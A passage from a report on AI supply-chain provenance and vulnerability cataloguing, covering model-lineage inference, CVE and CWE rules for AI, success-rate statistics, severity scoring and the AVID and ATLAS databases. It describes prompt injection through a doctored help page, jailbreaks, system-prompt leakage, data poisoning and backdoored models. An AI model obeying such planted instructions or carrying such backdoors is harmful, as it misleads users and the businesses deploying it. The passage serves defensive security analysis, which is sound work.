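Safronov and colleagues compare TAIBOM with SPDX, CycloneDX and model cards on four tasks: declaring training data, detecting poisoned data, detecting tampering and tracing the effects of a CVE. They compare only the designs and don't measure overhead or detection rates. For poisoning, TAIBOM mainly checks whether a dataset's hash still matches the signed version. This catches an intruder who alters the dataset after its owner signs it, but not an owner who poisons the data before signing. They also fault CycloneDX for lacking cryptographic links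 between AI components, which is a little unfair because AIBoMGen puts hashes and signatures in CycloneDX files.

TAIBOM acknowledges other limits, including that "trusted" doesn't mean secure. The scheme assumes that dataset providers are honest and signing keys are safe. If a signed dataset later turns out to be poisoned, somebody has to withdraw the signatures that depend on it, and TAIBOM has no procedure for that yet.

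Very large datasets may also be impractical to sign in full, so Safronov and colleagues suggest signing hashes of a sample. This would catch widespread changes but could easily miss small ones. If an attacker altered 10 blocks out of a million, a random 1 percent sample would have only about a 10 percent chance of including any of them. Sampling is therefore fairly weak protection against poisoning, which may need only a small number of examples.

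*Operationalising Artificial Intelligence Bills of Materials (AIBOMs) for Verifiable AI Provenance* (Radanliev, Santos and colleagues, May 2026) reports the most measurements. It describes a system for trusted research environments, the secure facilities where researchers analyse sensitive data such as health records. Software agents inspect a job before, during and after it runs, and write a signed CycloneDX file with hashes of the model, the container and the results. A Merkle tree links the results to the file. It combines hashes in pairs until one is left, so a change to any result changes the final hash.

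| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Fidelity when recreating software environments | 98.7% |
| Reported CVE matches that were correct (precision) | 96.2% |
| Actual CVE matches that the system found (recall) | 91.4% |
| Median time to check a file's structure | 47 milliseconds |
| Average time to add CVE data | 2.3 seconds per file |
| Analyst's time per validation | 41 minutes, down from 110 |

The CVE results cover 17 workflows, and the system mostly missed vulnerabilities in components that were undeclared or had ambiguous versions. Radanliev and colleagues therefore prefer hashes to names and flag a component as unverifiable if they can't match it with confidence. They describe their tests as controlled and based on replaying jobs, so the results may not carry over to ordinary use.

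None of the tests involved a producer who lied about lineage. The validator caught every error in a set of 25 files, but the errors were things like missing hashes and badly formatted dates. In the paper's sample file, the training data has a name and an ID number but no hash. A producer could name a respectable dataset there and train on something else. Radanliev and colleagues recommend dataset hashes in their discussion. These would let someone check later whether a particular copy of the data was the one declared, but they wouldn't prove that the producer had trained on it.

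### How much lineage public repositories record

For most public models, the only evidence of lineage is what the uploader chose to enter. Hugging Face has a field for the base model, but it is optional and nobody verifies it. Lan and colleagues examined all 2,751,212 model repositories on the site in March 2026 and found usable base-model information in only 25.8 percent. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026) reports a similar figure, 29.6 percent, for an earlier snapshot of 1,922,385 models.

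Some of these blanks are correct, because a model trained from scratch has no base model. But this explains very little of the gap, since Lan and colleagues found that fine-tuned models made up 99.6 percent of the models on the site by 2025. Popular models have better records, but the information was still missing for 54.3 percent of the top fifth by downloads, compared with more than 88 percent of those below the 40th percentile. Even the completed fields are unreliable, since users copy them from other repositories or edit them so that they no longer match the true lineage.

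Training data is even less well documented, and only 7.1 percent of the models in the *Permissive-Washing* snapshot had a declared dataset. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (Erfan, Ryan and Rahman, 2026) found datasets for 39 percent of models, but it covered only those with more than 100 downloads, which probably explains much of the difference.

Erfan and colleagues used an automatic tool to generate 97,940 AIBOMs from Hugging Face pages. Every AIBOM had a name, a version and a package URL, and 73 percent had a licence. The fields that come from model cards, such as training settings and limitations, were on average less than 20 percent complete. The mean score was 54.31 out of 100, which is rather generous because each file earned 20 points for the basic structure that the tool supplies, and the scoring checks only whether a field is filled in, not whether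 the entry is true. Identifying a public model is now easy to automate, but a tool can't retrieve the model's lineage if nobody recorded it.

The gaps also distort the lineages that do appear. *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting* (2026) compares lineages before and after estimating the missing entries. Seven patterns seemed to disappear from the completed data because they had become longer. In each, missing labels had hidden an earlier merge or fine-tune. This is worse for a catalogue than an obvious blank, because a chain that begins in the wrong place looks complete and gives an investigator no particular reason to look further back.

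### Inferring undeclared lineage

Because declared lineage is patchy, researchers have tried to recover it from the models themselves. If the weights are public, the simplest approach is to compare them. Bin Adil and Aamir's tool, modelDNA, samples 100 to 300 megabytes of a model that might be 15 gigabytes in full. It samples the same positions in every model, so it can compare them directly. Unlike a hash, this method can match a quantized copy to its original. A 4-bit copy of Mistral 7B had a similarity of 0.998 to the original, compared with 0.003 for an unrelated model of the same shape.

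The tool identified the correct parent for all 13 models in its main test and made no false matches among 107 unrelated pairs. These are good results, but the test was small, and a tool with a true false-match rate of nearly 3 percent could still make no errors in 107 pairs. That rate would be far too high for a tool used to accuse people of copying. The tool found no match for SOLAR-10.7B, whose developers had expanded an existing model from 32 layers to 48, because it can't yet align models of different depths.

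Merged models are harder to trace, but their weights are roughly a weighted sum of their parents' weights, so the tool can solve for the shares, adding up to one, that best reproduce the merged model. For Monarch-7B, whose creator had published shares of 0.36, 0.34 and 0.30, it recovered 0.371, 0.347 and 0.291. However, the user has to supply a list of possible parents. In another test, where the true parent was missing from the list, the tool assigned a share of 0.44 to a grandparent.

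Similarity is the same in both directions, so it can't show which of two models came first. *Witness Overlap* (Li, Zeng et al., 2026) solves this with a third model from the same family, called a witness. When two teams fine-tune one parent for different purposes, the changes from the parent to each child point in unrelated directions, roughly at right angles. The parent and the other child lie in broadly the same direction when measured from one of the children.

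The cosine of the angle expresses this as a number, where 0 is a right angle and 1 is the same direction. Let ρ be the cosine between the two children's changes, as measured from the parent, and let λ be the size of the first child's change divided by the size of the witness's. Measured from the first child, the cosine is

(λ − ρ) / √(λ² + 1 − 2λρ).

If the two changes are equally large and at right angles, λ is 1 and ρ is 0. The cosine is 0 measured from the parent and about 0.71 measured from the child, so the model with the lower cosine is the parent. This rule holds whenever ρ is less than λ/2. It can fail if the child changed very little compared with the witness, or if the two changed in similar ways.

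On 176 language models from 16 families, the method picked the right parent 95.3 percent of the time with one witness, compared with 74 to 77 percent for two earlier methods. It also usually placed merged models correctly below their common ancestor. But Li and colleagues took their reference answers from Hugging Face's lineage information, which has the problems described above, so some may be wrong. The method requires the model's family to be known already, and Li and colleagues didn't test it against deliberate tampering.

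Other methods rely on a model's behaviour, so they are useful when the weights are secret. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (2025) compares how two models respond to the same prompts. With 3,000 prompts per model, the test found 80 to 90 percent of the real links, and 90 to 95 percent of the links it reported were real. Adding prompts doesn't always improve the results, because the test starts to detect weaker similarities between models that have no common origin.

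When Li and colleagues tried this test on their own collection, it missed 14 of 160 real links and reported one false link among 2,400 unrelated pairs. A catalogue that checked 100,000 models against 40 possible ancestors would have to compare four million pairs. At the same rate, that would produce well over a thousand false links, although a single error is a very rough basis for estimating a rate. The test would be better suited to checking a specific suspected link than to filling in the whole graph.

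Ogawa and colleagues try to recover whole family trees of models, including the direction of each link, from the probabilities that the models assign to given texts. Fine-tuning raises the probability of the training text, and later descendants tend to inherit the increase. A model and its direct parent should therefore differ clearly on only one training task. On 25 small trees that the researchers built, the method chose the right parent 74 percent of the time with the actual training examples and 56 percent with similar text. Choosing at random would be right about 17 percent of the time in most of these trees.

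Some of the results behind this average were poor. With similar text and a larger Llama model at the root, accuracy was 23 percent, worse than guessing that every model descends directly from the root. The method also assumes that the investigator knows the root and all the possible training tasks, that no model is missing from the tree, and that nobody has merged any models. Few real investigations would meet all these conditions.

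A customer of a hosted service often has even less to work with, because the service may return only text. *Stemma* (2026) describes a test that needs only text from the hosted model, but it also needs the suspected source model's probabilities for each next word. Quillby could use the test to check whether "corvane-large" derives from a particular open model, but not whether it derives from a secret one. The test also assumes that Corvane isn't detecting the test questions and altering its answers.

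A determined producer can defeat many of these methods. Bin Adil and Aamir note that someone can rearrange a model's weights without changing its behaviour, which breaks most direct comparisons, though some mathematical properties of the weights stay the same. No method based on weights can detect distillation, because the student model shares no weights with its teacher. Comparing weights would therefore not connect Wren to Linnet, even though Wren may have learned some of Linnet's faults.

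Even a strong statistical match may not settle whether one model derives from another. In July 2025, an anonymous group reported a correlation of 0.927 between patterns in the weights of Huawei's Pangu Pro MoE and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B, when unrelated models typically score between 0.3 and 0.7. Huawei denied that its model derived from Alibaba's. A catalogue could still include such a link if it labelled the link as inferred, gave the method and score, and kept it separate from links declared by a producer or signed by a third party. An investigator could then use the link as a reason to test Pangu for a flaw found in Qwen, without having to resolve the dispute.

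## What counts as an AI vulnerability and how to describe one

In early 2026, the AI Vulnerability Database (AVID) stopped adding vulnerability entries. It kept its older entries but now files every new submission as a "report", a record that somebody observed a failure. Majumdar explains in *What's New in AVID* that people who work on AI security have not yet agreed on a definition of an AI vulnerability. The same update added 277 reports, so AVID can collect evidence without a definition.

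The label still matters in practice because a failure that counts as a vulnerability can receive a CVE identifier. Keller points out in *No CVE, no problem* that findings without one end up in scattered blogs and advisories under different names, and security teams can't easily tell which ones describe the same problem. The complaint is fair, though Keller works for a company that sells security software.

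### Which cases the CVE programme accepts

The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), in force since 25 August, define a vulnerability in two parts. The first covers weaknesses that someone can exploit to harm confidentiality, integrity or availability. Roughly, these mean that secrets stay secret, data and behaviour stay correct, and the system keeps working. The second part is wider and covers "conditions or behaviors" that allow someone to violate a security policy, even an implicit one. A model's tendency to follow strangers' instructions could fit the second part fairly easily.

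The organisations that assign identifiers apply this definition case by case. They must not base a decision solely on whether the product uses AI. If they can't decide after a good-faith effort, they should assign an identifier, so that people at least have a name for the problem.

| Case | Example | CVE identifier? |
|---|---|---|
| Coding error in AI software | SQL injection in the LiteLLM gateway | Yes |
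| Poisoned dataset or model file | An intruder plants a backdoor in Linnet 8B | Possibly |
| System that obeys instructions hidden in its input | A doctored help page makes Quillby's assistant request a refund | Often, if security suffers |
| Model whose safeguards a user can bypass | A user obtains text that the developer meant to block | Usually not |
| Bias or error with no attacker | A model gives an honest user the wrong dose | No |

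Coding errors are the easy case, and some apparent attacks on models exploit them. For example, some file formats for model weights can also contain code that runs when someone loads the file. The defect is in the format and the software that runs the code, and converting the weights to a safer format removes the danger.

Poisoning is harder to classify. The rules forbid CVE identifiers for general-purpose malicious code, because a virus isn't a defect in somebody's product. But they allow one for a product that someone has maliciously modified, including by adding a backdoor, so an intruder's changes to Linnet 8B would qualify. It's much less clear whether an identifier should be assigned if Linnet's developer had built in the backdoor from the start, or if the poisoned data were in a public dataset that no one sells as a product.

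Practice is most developed for hidden instructions, or prompt injection, in which a system follows text as a command when it should treat it as information. The CVE Program formed an AI working group in August 2024. Keller reports that one of the group's early conclusions was that a prompt that merely slips past a detector generally shouldn't get a CVE identifier, but it can if it leads to a familiar security problem such as exposed personal data. A November 2026 record fits this approach. It covers REMS, an OpsTree monitoring product whose chat assistant would reveal its hidden system prompt to any user with an account.

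Most jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards, fall outside the programme because of a rule written for ordinary security tools. Under this rule, organisations should not treat the bypassing of an "inherently imperfect" detection or protection technique as a vulnerability. Virus scanners, for example, miss some viruses, and each miss doesn't need its own identifier. Safety training is imperfect in much the same way. The rule makes exceptions for techniques that are fundamentally ineffective and for specific bugs in their implementation, so a coding mistake that switched off a filter would still count as a vulnerability.

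OpenAI (2025) makes a similar distinction for its own products. Its policy for assigning identifiers excludes jailbreaks, hallucinations (false statements that the model makes up) and policy bypasses, and directs people who find them to other reporting channels. OpenAI nevertheless calls these problems "AI model safety vulnerabilities" in the same policy.

The CVE Program's rules fairly clearly exclude bias and honest mistakes, since a condition with no security impact shouldn't count as a vulnerability. But the same wrong answer can belong in another row of the table if an attacker causes it. An attacker who plants a page that makes the assistant give the wrong dose has damaged the integrity of its output, and the system may have a vulnerability in how it handles retrieved text. A catalogue that filed records only by their effects would group this attack with an honest mistake, although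 the two need different fixes.

Whether a flaw receives an identifier also depends on where the software runs. OpenAI says it will generally not reserve identifiers for problems on its own servers, because its policy focuses on software it distributes and on cases that require users to act. Amazon, however, assigned CVE-2026-136267 to a flaw in Kiro Web, an online service where AI agents work in a customer's development environment, even though it had already fixed the flaw and customers did not need to act. If a supplier refuses to assign an identifier and the vulnerability is already public, a more senior organisation in the programme must decide whether the vulnerability is real and, if so, direct someone else to assign one.

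The people who run the CVE programme have also found the subject difficult. In January 2025, a survey by the AI working group on assigning identifiers had "surprisingly mixed results" (CVE Program, 2025). By October the group had drafted a playbook for companies that release AI products. The CVE Program's *CVE Board Meeting Minutes* (2025) record its view that most issues arise in applications that use models, rather than in the models.

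### Should a model have its own CVEs?

NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* argues for the narrower scope by comparing a model to a database. When an attacker extracts secrets from a database by SQL injection, the database has correctly run the query it received. The fault lies in the application, which let the attacker write part of the query. In NVIDIA's view, a model that an attacker misleads is likewise performing inference as designed, so any CVE identifier should go to the application that exposed the model.

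NVIDIA would give a model a CVE only if the model fails at its intended function in a way that breaches security, and the problem is specific enough to that model that an identifier would help somebody fix it. If every model can leak some of its training data, a separate entry for each model only repeats what people already know. NVIDIA accepts deliberate poisoning as the one possible exception, because a backdoored file is a distinct object that people can track and remove.

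The database comparison is weaker than it looks. SQL's strict grammar lets a programmer separate commands from data reliably enough to prevent injection, but prompts offer no such separation. CWE's *Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting* notes that a model often has no way to distinguish malicious instructions from legitimate ones. NVIDIA's argument is stronger if "application" includes the model's permissions. Quillby can require an employee to approve every refund, even though it can't guarantee that its assistant will ignore a doctored help page.

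A general rule of the CVE Program covers cases where many products are vulnerable because they use the same outside component. If the component can be used securely, each product that uses it insecurely gets its own identifier. Otherwise, a single identifier covers them all. The programme gives prompt injection flaws in individual applications their own identifiers, so it is in effect treating language models as components that developers can use securely. This is plausible for a shop's AI assistant with few permissions, but harder to believe for an agent that must read strangers' email and act on it without supervision.

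NVIDIA's second test is also hard to apply to the Kiro Web record. Under certain conditions, text that an agent repeated back to its user could make the service run an attacker's commands. The record links this to agents running specific models "such as" DeepSeek v3.2, GLM-5, Qwen3-coder-next and two versions of MiniMax. The choice of model evidently mattered, so other companies building similar tools would have found information about individual models useful. But Amazon fixed the problem in its own service, as NVIDIA would have recommended, and the people who run those five models may have had nothing to repair.

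CWE's *Weaknesses Related to AI/ML Products* explains that CWE defines most weaknesses by insecure behaviour, whether it results from design, code, configuration or training, and rejects the idea that data-driven faults are a separate kind of weakness. On this view, a model can have a weakness even if its weights are "just numbers". The document also notes that many publicly reported AI vulnerabilities come from ordinary programming weaknesses, which supports NVIDIA's description of where most of the problems are.

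Others want a separate system. *Establishing Minimum Elements* proposes a dedicated AI vulnerability database because CVE and NVD suit flaws in static code. Bieringer, Mc Gregor and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, go further and call attempts to adapt existing reporting methods "doomed to fail". Their main reasons are that AI attacks tend to work on whole families of models, which makes it hard to name the affected product, and that companies keep their models and data secret, so outsiders often can't reproduce a reported flaw. They want an independent third party to oversee the reporting of AI security incidents.

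CVE records for prompt injection now exist and name products, versions and fixes, so "doomed" is too strong for applications. The secrecy argument is more persuasive, but it would apply equally to a new database, which would have no more access to OpenAI's or Anthropic's weights than the CVE Program has.

A catalogue could avoid much of this dispute by accepting every flaw and recording the contested facts in separate fields: whether there is an attacker, which security property is affected, and who can fix the flaw. A security team could then filter for flaws that meet the narrow definition, and a hospital could search for flaws that lead to wrong doses. However, someone would have to fill in those fields and defend the entries when a supplier objects.

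The dispute matters more now that AI-related CVEs are no longer rare. TrendAI's *Fault Lines in the AI Ecosystem* counts 2,130 of them in 2025, or 4.42 percent of all CVEs that year. Any such count depends on the definition of "AI-related". For instance, *AI-related Vulnerabilities within CVEs* (Maugeri, 2025) separates flaws in the AI supply chain from adversarial attacks on AI, and a count that left out the supply chain could be far lower.

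### RAND's 31 classes

*A Structured Approach to Identifying and Characterizing AI Vulnerabilities* (Alhajjar, Romanosky and colleagues, 2026), a July study from the US research organisation RAND, examines what could go wrong at each stage of a generative AI system and why. It starts with the training data and continues through tokenization (splitting text into units) and the layers of the transformer, the usual design for language models, to the interfaces that users see. Most earlier taxonomies start from attacks, which can be misleading because one attack may exploit several weaknesses, each of which may also allow other attacks.

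They find 31 classes of vulnerability and judge that most differ fundamentally from ordinary software flaws. Since the classes are general types of defect, most would probably fit better in CWE than in CVE.

In their assessment, training data carries the greatest overall risk of any component. Poisoned or unverified data can leave a lasting weakness in a model, which then spreads to every system that uses the model. The points where outside text enters a running system are also badly exposed. These include the context window (all the text the model can take into account at once) and the software that retrieves documents. An attacker can reach them by getting text in front of the model, without taking part in its training.

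Alhajjar and colleagues consider many of the vulnerabilities only partly patchable. A programmer can fix a missing check by adding it, but a model's openness to manipulation may come from its training objective or architecture, in which case no single line of code or parameter is wrong. Retraining may reduce the behaviour without eliminating it, and the next version may have it too. Alhajjar and colleagues therefore recommend treating such problems as structural risks and managing them with limits on what the system can do, checks on where data came from, and continuous monitoring.

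This doesn't by itself keep these problems out of CVE, because under the programme's rules an organisation should assign an identifier whether or not a fix exists. But it can be hard to decide how many identifiers to assign. The rules count two problems as separate vulnerabilities if they are "independently fixable", which is hard to judge when neither has a complete fix. If the organisation is still unsure, it should assign one identifier.

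Model lineage also makes vulnerabilities hard to count. Products that share vulnerable code must share one identifier, but products that only might share it should get separate ones. Linnet 8B and its fine-tuned descendants may all contain the same backdoor, even though their weight files all differ. A cautious organisation might give each descendant its own identifier, and the catalogue would then need to link the records to show that they describe one problem.

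RAND also calls for criteria for cataloguing AI vulnerabilities, to help people decide how to classify an AI weakness and where it belongs in existing systems. The CVE Program's rules include general tests but leave much to the judgement of the organisations that assign identifiers, and those organisations won't always agree.

### What CWE has added for AI

*Establishing Minimum Elements*, first posted in 2024, proposed AI-CWE, a separate list of weakness types with four broad classes: weak validation that lets malicious samples in, poor data filtering, learning algorithms that crafted inputs can mislead, and inadequate protection of private data.

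CWE has since expanded its own list. As of April 2026 it grouped 17 weaknesses under AI, of which 13 are ordinary ones that often appear in AI products, such as command injection and missing authorisation. The four specific to AI are:

- **CWE-1039**, a recognition system that doesn't properly handle inputs someone has altered to fool it. It predates the others, and CWE revised it substantially in April 2025.
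- **CWE-1426**, a product that doesn't adequately check what a generative model produces.
- **CWE-1427**, a product that builds prompts in a way that lets outside text pass for the developer's instructions. This is the entry for prompt injection, added in November 2024.
- **CWE-1434**, a model running with settings that cause an unacceptably high rate of errors. CWE added it in September 2025.

The two lists overlap only partly. CWE-1039 roughly matches the proposed class for misleading inputs, but none of the four AI-specific entries covers poisoned training data, which RAND considers the greatest risk, or models that reveal private records they learned from. Three of the four describe mistakes by whoever builds a product around a model. These entries are more practical, because a developer can act on "check the output" much more easily than on "make the learning algorithm more resilient",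 but they cover few weaknesses in the model itself.

Weaknesses are difficult to separate from attacks in both lists. According to CWE, this is still difficult for AI because most research has concentrated on attacks. The 2024 proposal's sample entry, "Inadequate Input Filtering", shows how easily the two are confused. It lists the weakness as arising when the model is running, but the mitigation is a defence against poisoning, which happens during training.

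CWE (2026) released version 5.0 on 28 October with 956 weaknesses. Entries can now include the stage of AI development at which a weakness arises, which should help especially with poisoning. Ordinary software phases such as "implementation" described these stages badly. Judging by CWE's list of changes between versions, the group of AI-specific weaknesses kept the same four members.

People also need to apply the labels correctly, and CWE restricts some of them. In 2025, CWE's *Improper Validation of Generative AI Output* carried a notice discouraging its use for real vulnerabilities. CWE-1427 has no such restriction, but according to its guidance, a different entry may be better for jailbreaks and for prompts that include text from untrusted third parties. The doctored help page is that kind of text, so even this textbook prompt injection might need another label.

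By early December 2026, 32 vulnerability records cited CWE-1427, the label for prompt injection. One of them concerns the IBM i operating system, where a program calls a library without specifying exactly which one, so an attacker can substitute their own. This flaw has nothing to do with prompts, and the label may be a slip for CWE-427, which covers programs that look for files in places an attacker controls. A researcher who counted prompt injections by label would include this record, and one error among 32 is enough to distort a small dataset.

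### What a usable record contains

A CVE record must name at least one product that is or may be affected. It must also give the vulnerability's type or cause, with an allowance for causes not yet determined. It can use dates instead of version numbers, which is useful for hosted services. For example, the structured field in the Kiro Web record covers the service from 18 May to 30 October 2026.

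The record is weaker on the AI side. The structured field lists only Kiro Web as a product, and the five models appear only in the written description, so a search of the affected products for GLM-5 would miss the record. The description introduces the models with "such as", so it is unclear whether other models behave the same way. The dates also differ slightly, since the description refers to versions before 30 October while the structured field includes that day.

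*Establishing Minimum Elements* proposes 15 fields for an AI vulnerability. Five identify the flaw and where it occurs (an identifier, the model's details, the affected products, the vendor and a description), and five explain it (weakness type, root cause, impact, severity and how someone could exploit it). The other five are the mitigation, references, report date, reporter and status. The list is reasonable for a bug that either exists or doesn't, but it has no field for how many times anyone tried the attack or how often it worked.

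The paper's sample record describes membership inference, in which an attacker works out whether a particular person's data was in the training set. The record covers a Google service and an Amazon service together, gives the version as "2017", names Facebook as the model's creator, and rates the problem 9.0 out of 10. Nobody could use this information to repeat the test or find out whether the attack succeeded half the time or nearly always. Although the record names two products, it describes a method that may work on many models.

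A record that someone else can check needs more detail about the test. Suppose that a researcher hides instructions in a help page and gets Quillby's assistant to request a refund that no customer wanted:

| Field | Invented entry |
|---|---|
| Exact version | Quillby Assistant 2.3, running quillby-linnet 1.4, with a hash of the weights |
| Settings | Temperature 0.7; standing prompt of 1 October 2026; refund tool connected, no approval step |
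| Access needed | Permission to edit one help page |
| Number of trials | 200, each with different wording |
| Success rate | 12 of 200, or 6% |
| Evaluator | A program that checked whether the assistant sent a refund request |
| Mitigation | Have an employee approve refunds; Quillby can do this itself |

Temperature controls how randomly the model chooses each word. At a high setting, the same prompt can produce very different answers, so a success rate reported without the temperature may be impossible to reproduce. The approval step belongs in the same field because it determines whether a successful attack costs the shop any money.

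The evaluator is the person or program that decides whether an attempt succeeded. Checking for a refund request is simple, and two people would get the same answer. Deciding whether an answer is harmful or biased takes judgement, and researchers often leave it to another model. Suppose the true failure rate is 1 percent, and the evaluator catches every real failure but wrongly flags 2 percent of harmless answers. The measured rate will be about 3 percent, and about two out of three recorded failures will be mistakes. For rare failures, a record should therefore include the evaluator's own error rate, or at least enough examples for someone to check.

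### Behaviour that appears only sometimes

If an attack succeeds with probability p on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If an attack has a 1 percent chance of succeeding on each attempt, the chance that it succeeds at least once in 100 attempts is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 percent.

| Success rate per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
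|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 1% | 10% | 63% | Over 99.9% |
| 10% | 65% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |

The same arithmetic limits what a clean test can prove. Suppose a tester makes 100 attempts and none succeeds. A true success rate of 1 percent would produce that result 37 percent of the time, so the tester can't rule it out. Testers usually rule out only rates that would produce a clean result less than 5 percent of the time. Solving (1 − p)¹⁰⁰ = 0.05 gives p of about 3 percent, so any rate up to about 3 percent remains possible. This limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of attempts, so lowering it to 0.1 percent takes about 3,000 attempts with no successes.

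The Quillby record has a margin of error too. Twelve successes in 200 attempts give an estimated rate of 6 percent, with a 95 percent interval of about 3.5 to 10 percent. If Quillby then installs a filter, repeats the test 100 times and sees no successes, the true rate could still be close to 3 percent. The filter may only have halved the rate, and an attacker who made 100 attempts would then have a 95 percent chance of succeeding at least once. "No successes in 100 trials, 14 November" would therefore be a more accurate entry than "patched".

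All of this assumes that attempts are independent, which they often aren't. Suppose one wording in every 100 always works and the rest never do, so the average success rate is 1 percent. A tester who picks one wording at random and runs it 100 times has only a 1 percent chance of finding the flaw. A tester who picks 100 wordings at random and runs each once has about a 63 percent chance. Both tests involve 100 trials, so a record should also state how many different prompts the tester used. The problem is worse at a temperature of zero, because a model tends to give nearly the same answer every time, so repeating a prompt adds almost no information.

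Attackers also learn from their failures and change their approach, so their real chances of success may be higher than the formula predicts. A supplier could lower those chances by blocking an account after several suspicious attempts. The success rate per attempt is still worth recording because readers can combine it with their own retry limits.

RAND recommends testing of this kind, with many simulated attempts under varying conditions. For a flaw that can cause harm without an attacker, the number of users matters instead of the number of attempts. A model that gives a dangerous answer once in 1,000 conversations will do so about 50 times a day in a service that handles 50,000 conversations a day, even if every user is honest.

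### Severity scores

CVSS scores ordinary bugs on the assumption that a working attack will keep working, and it doesn't measure how often an attack succeeds. An assessor can record that an attack is complex or depends on special conditions, but only by choosing from a few fixed options. Two prompt injections that do the same damage could get the same score even if one succeeds 90 percent of the time and the other 0.5 percent.

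Amazon scored the Kiro Web flaw 8.8 under CVSS version 3.1 and 7.5 under version 4.0 on the same day. Unlike version 3.1, version 4.0 has a separate entry for conditions that must already exist on the target. Amazon marked these as present, probably because the attack required certain models. Neither score includes a success rate, so a reader can't tell whether an attacker would need one attempt or hundreds.

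The impact side of CVSS also fits AI poorly. The base score measures damage to confidentiality, integrity and availability. A model that gives honest users the wrong drug dose harms none of these in the usual sense, so an assessor who followed the scheme literally would have to score the impact as zero. The OpsTree assistant's scores of 4.3 and 5.3 are based on a small loss of confidentiality. According to the record, the leaked instructions could also help someone design further attacks, but the scores don't include this.

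*Establishing Minimum Elements for Effective Vulnerability Management in AI Software* suggests two changes. The first is to add measures specific to AI, such as how susceptible a model is to poisoning or how well it copes with altered inputs. The paper doesn't settle how to measure these consistently across systems as different as a chatbot and a medical scanner, and it gives no formula for the 9.0 in its sample record. The second is dynamic scoring, in which automated tools periodically retest the system and update the score if its behaviour has changed.

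It seems better to record the damage from a successful attack, the success rate per attempt and the ease of retrying as separate facts, and let each organisation combine them. Multiplying severity by success rate could be badly misleading because it leaves out how easily an attacker can retry. At 0.5 percent per attempt, an attacker who can retry freely has a more than 99 percent chance of succeeding at least once in 1,000 attempts. The same rate is much less alarming if each attempt requires a different employee to open a doctored document.

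Existing tools already do part of this. CISA labels many CVE records with whether anyone has exploited the flaw, whether an attacker could automate the attack, and how much control the attacker would gain. It labelled the Kiro Web flaw as unexploited and not automatable, with total technical impact. AVID now lets people attach several classification schemes to the same evidence, so a security team can use CVSS while a policy team uses its own categories.

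Dynamic scoring would suit hosted models, which can change without notice, but it would require a lot of testing. Confirming that a flaw's rate is still below 0.1 percent takes about 3,000 attempts in which the flaw never appears. One round of tests for a catalogue of 1,000 such flaws would take three million attempts, plus the work of checking for the evaluator's mistakes.

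## What the existing public catalogues contain

Several public catalogues collect information about AI failures and attacks. Depending on the catalogue, a record might describe a flaw in one product, a method of attack, a test result, or an event that hurt somebody. To find out whether a flaw affects their own system, people usually have to search more than one catalogue and match the records by hand.

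### AVID: failures and test results

The AI Vulnerability Database (AVID) began in 2022. Majumdar's *Introducing AVID v0.1* announced a first release of 13 vulnerabilities and 5 reports. In that release, a vulnerability was a general way for an AI system to fail. The OECD gives the example of gender bias in the language model bert-base-uncased, which two reports measured with different tests and data. The OECD identifies the second report as AVID-2022-R0002, but AVID's own list uses that number for a test of another model, xlm-roberta-base.

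Besides the bias tests, AVID's early entries included an Uber self-driving car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona and a security robot that ended up in a fountain. AVID sorted entries by effect (security, ethics or performance) and by the stage of development at which the problem arose. The collection grew slowly. *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems*, a March 2026 paper by researchers at Orange Innovation Poland, counted 40 vulnerabilities and only 10 reports.

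That count was soon out of date, because AVID rebuilt the database in early 2026. It now covers only general-purpose AI, which Majumdar divides into open-weight models, closed systems such as ChatGPT, developer tools, and finished applications and agents. The older entries are still there, marked as legacy records. The 277 reports in the first batch came from four kinds of source:

- CVE records for AI software, which AVID took from a security newsletter by a firm called Mileva
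- automated tests of language models, including scans with garak, a free tool that sends a model batches of attack prompts
- CVE records for OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent
- failures that companies such as Wiz and Mindgard had reported

By 23 March 2026, AVID's *Database* listed 707 reports for that year alone, plus 33 from earlier years.

| Kind of report (2026) | Number |
|---|---|
| garak scans of six models | 511 |
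| Vulnerabilities with a CVE number in the title | 93 |
| Jailbreaks and prompt injections | 66 |
| Other flaws in products | 30 |
| Benchmark results | 7 |

AVID's total overstates how much it contains. Each garak probe, a set of prompts for one kind of failure, gets its own report, so five of the six models have 88 reports each. One probe hides instructions in Morse code and another in braille. Each report's title records only that someone ran the probe on the model, so the 511 reports can't be read as a count of failures.

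AVID grades its evidence. An "issue" rests on one or a few examples, an "advisory" on several incidents, and a "measurement" on data with a metric. A "detection" is a measurement that a threshold or statistical test marks as critical. The list has only five detections, all of them bias tests from 2022. The garak scans are all classed as measurements, so either nobody has applied a threshold to them or none has crossed it.

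AVID covers few ordinary software flaws. Only 26 of its reports have a CVE number from 2025 in the title, whereas TrendAI counted 2,130 AI-related CVEs that year. The comparison is rough because TrendAI's definition may be wider and the year in a CVE number isn't always the year of publication. Still, a company that searched only AVID would miss nearly all of those CVEs.

AVID's free Python toolkit could narrow the gap. It can import garak scans, results from the testing framework Inspect AI, MITRE ATLAS case studies, and NVD entries by CVE number. Because early contributors disliked filling in long forms, it can also use an AI agent to draft a report from a web page. This should increase the number of submissions, though somebody still has to check the draft against the page.

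AVID's original classification is now one of several in a library that uses a standard format for sharing threat information. The AI Risk and Vulnerability Alliance, a US non-profit, runs the database and plans a release every week or two. AVID is open source, but its database page gives no licence, which could deter companies from reusing the records. VulnCheck (2025), however, already includes AVID in its commercial vulnerability data.

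### MITRE ATLAS: methods of attack

MITRE ATLAS describes attacks on AI systems in terms of tactics and techniques. A tactic is something an attacker wants to achieve, such as getting access to a model, and a technique is a way of achieving it. ATLAS also lists mitigations, which are defences against techniques, and case studies, which reconstruct attacks step by step. It is modelled on ATT&CK, MITRE's widely used catalogue of attacks on ordinary computer networks.

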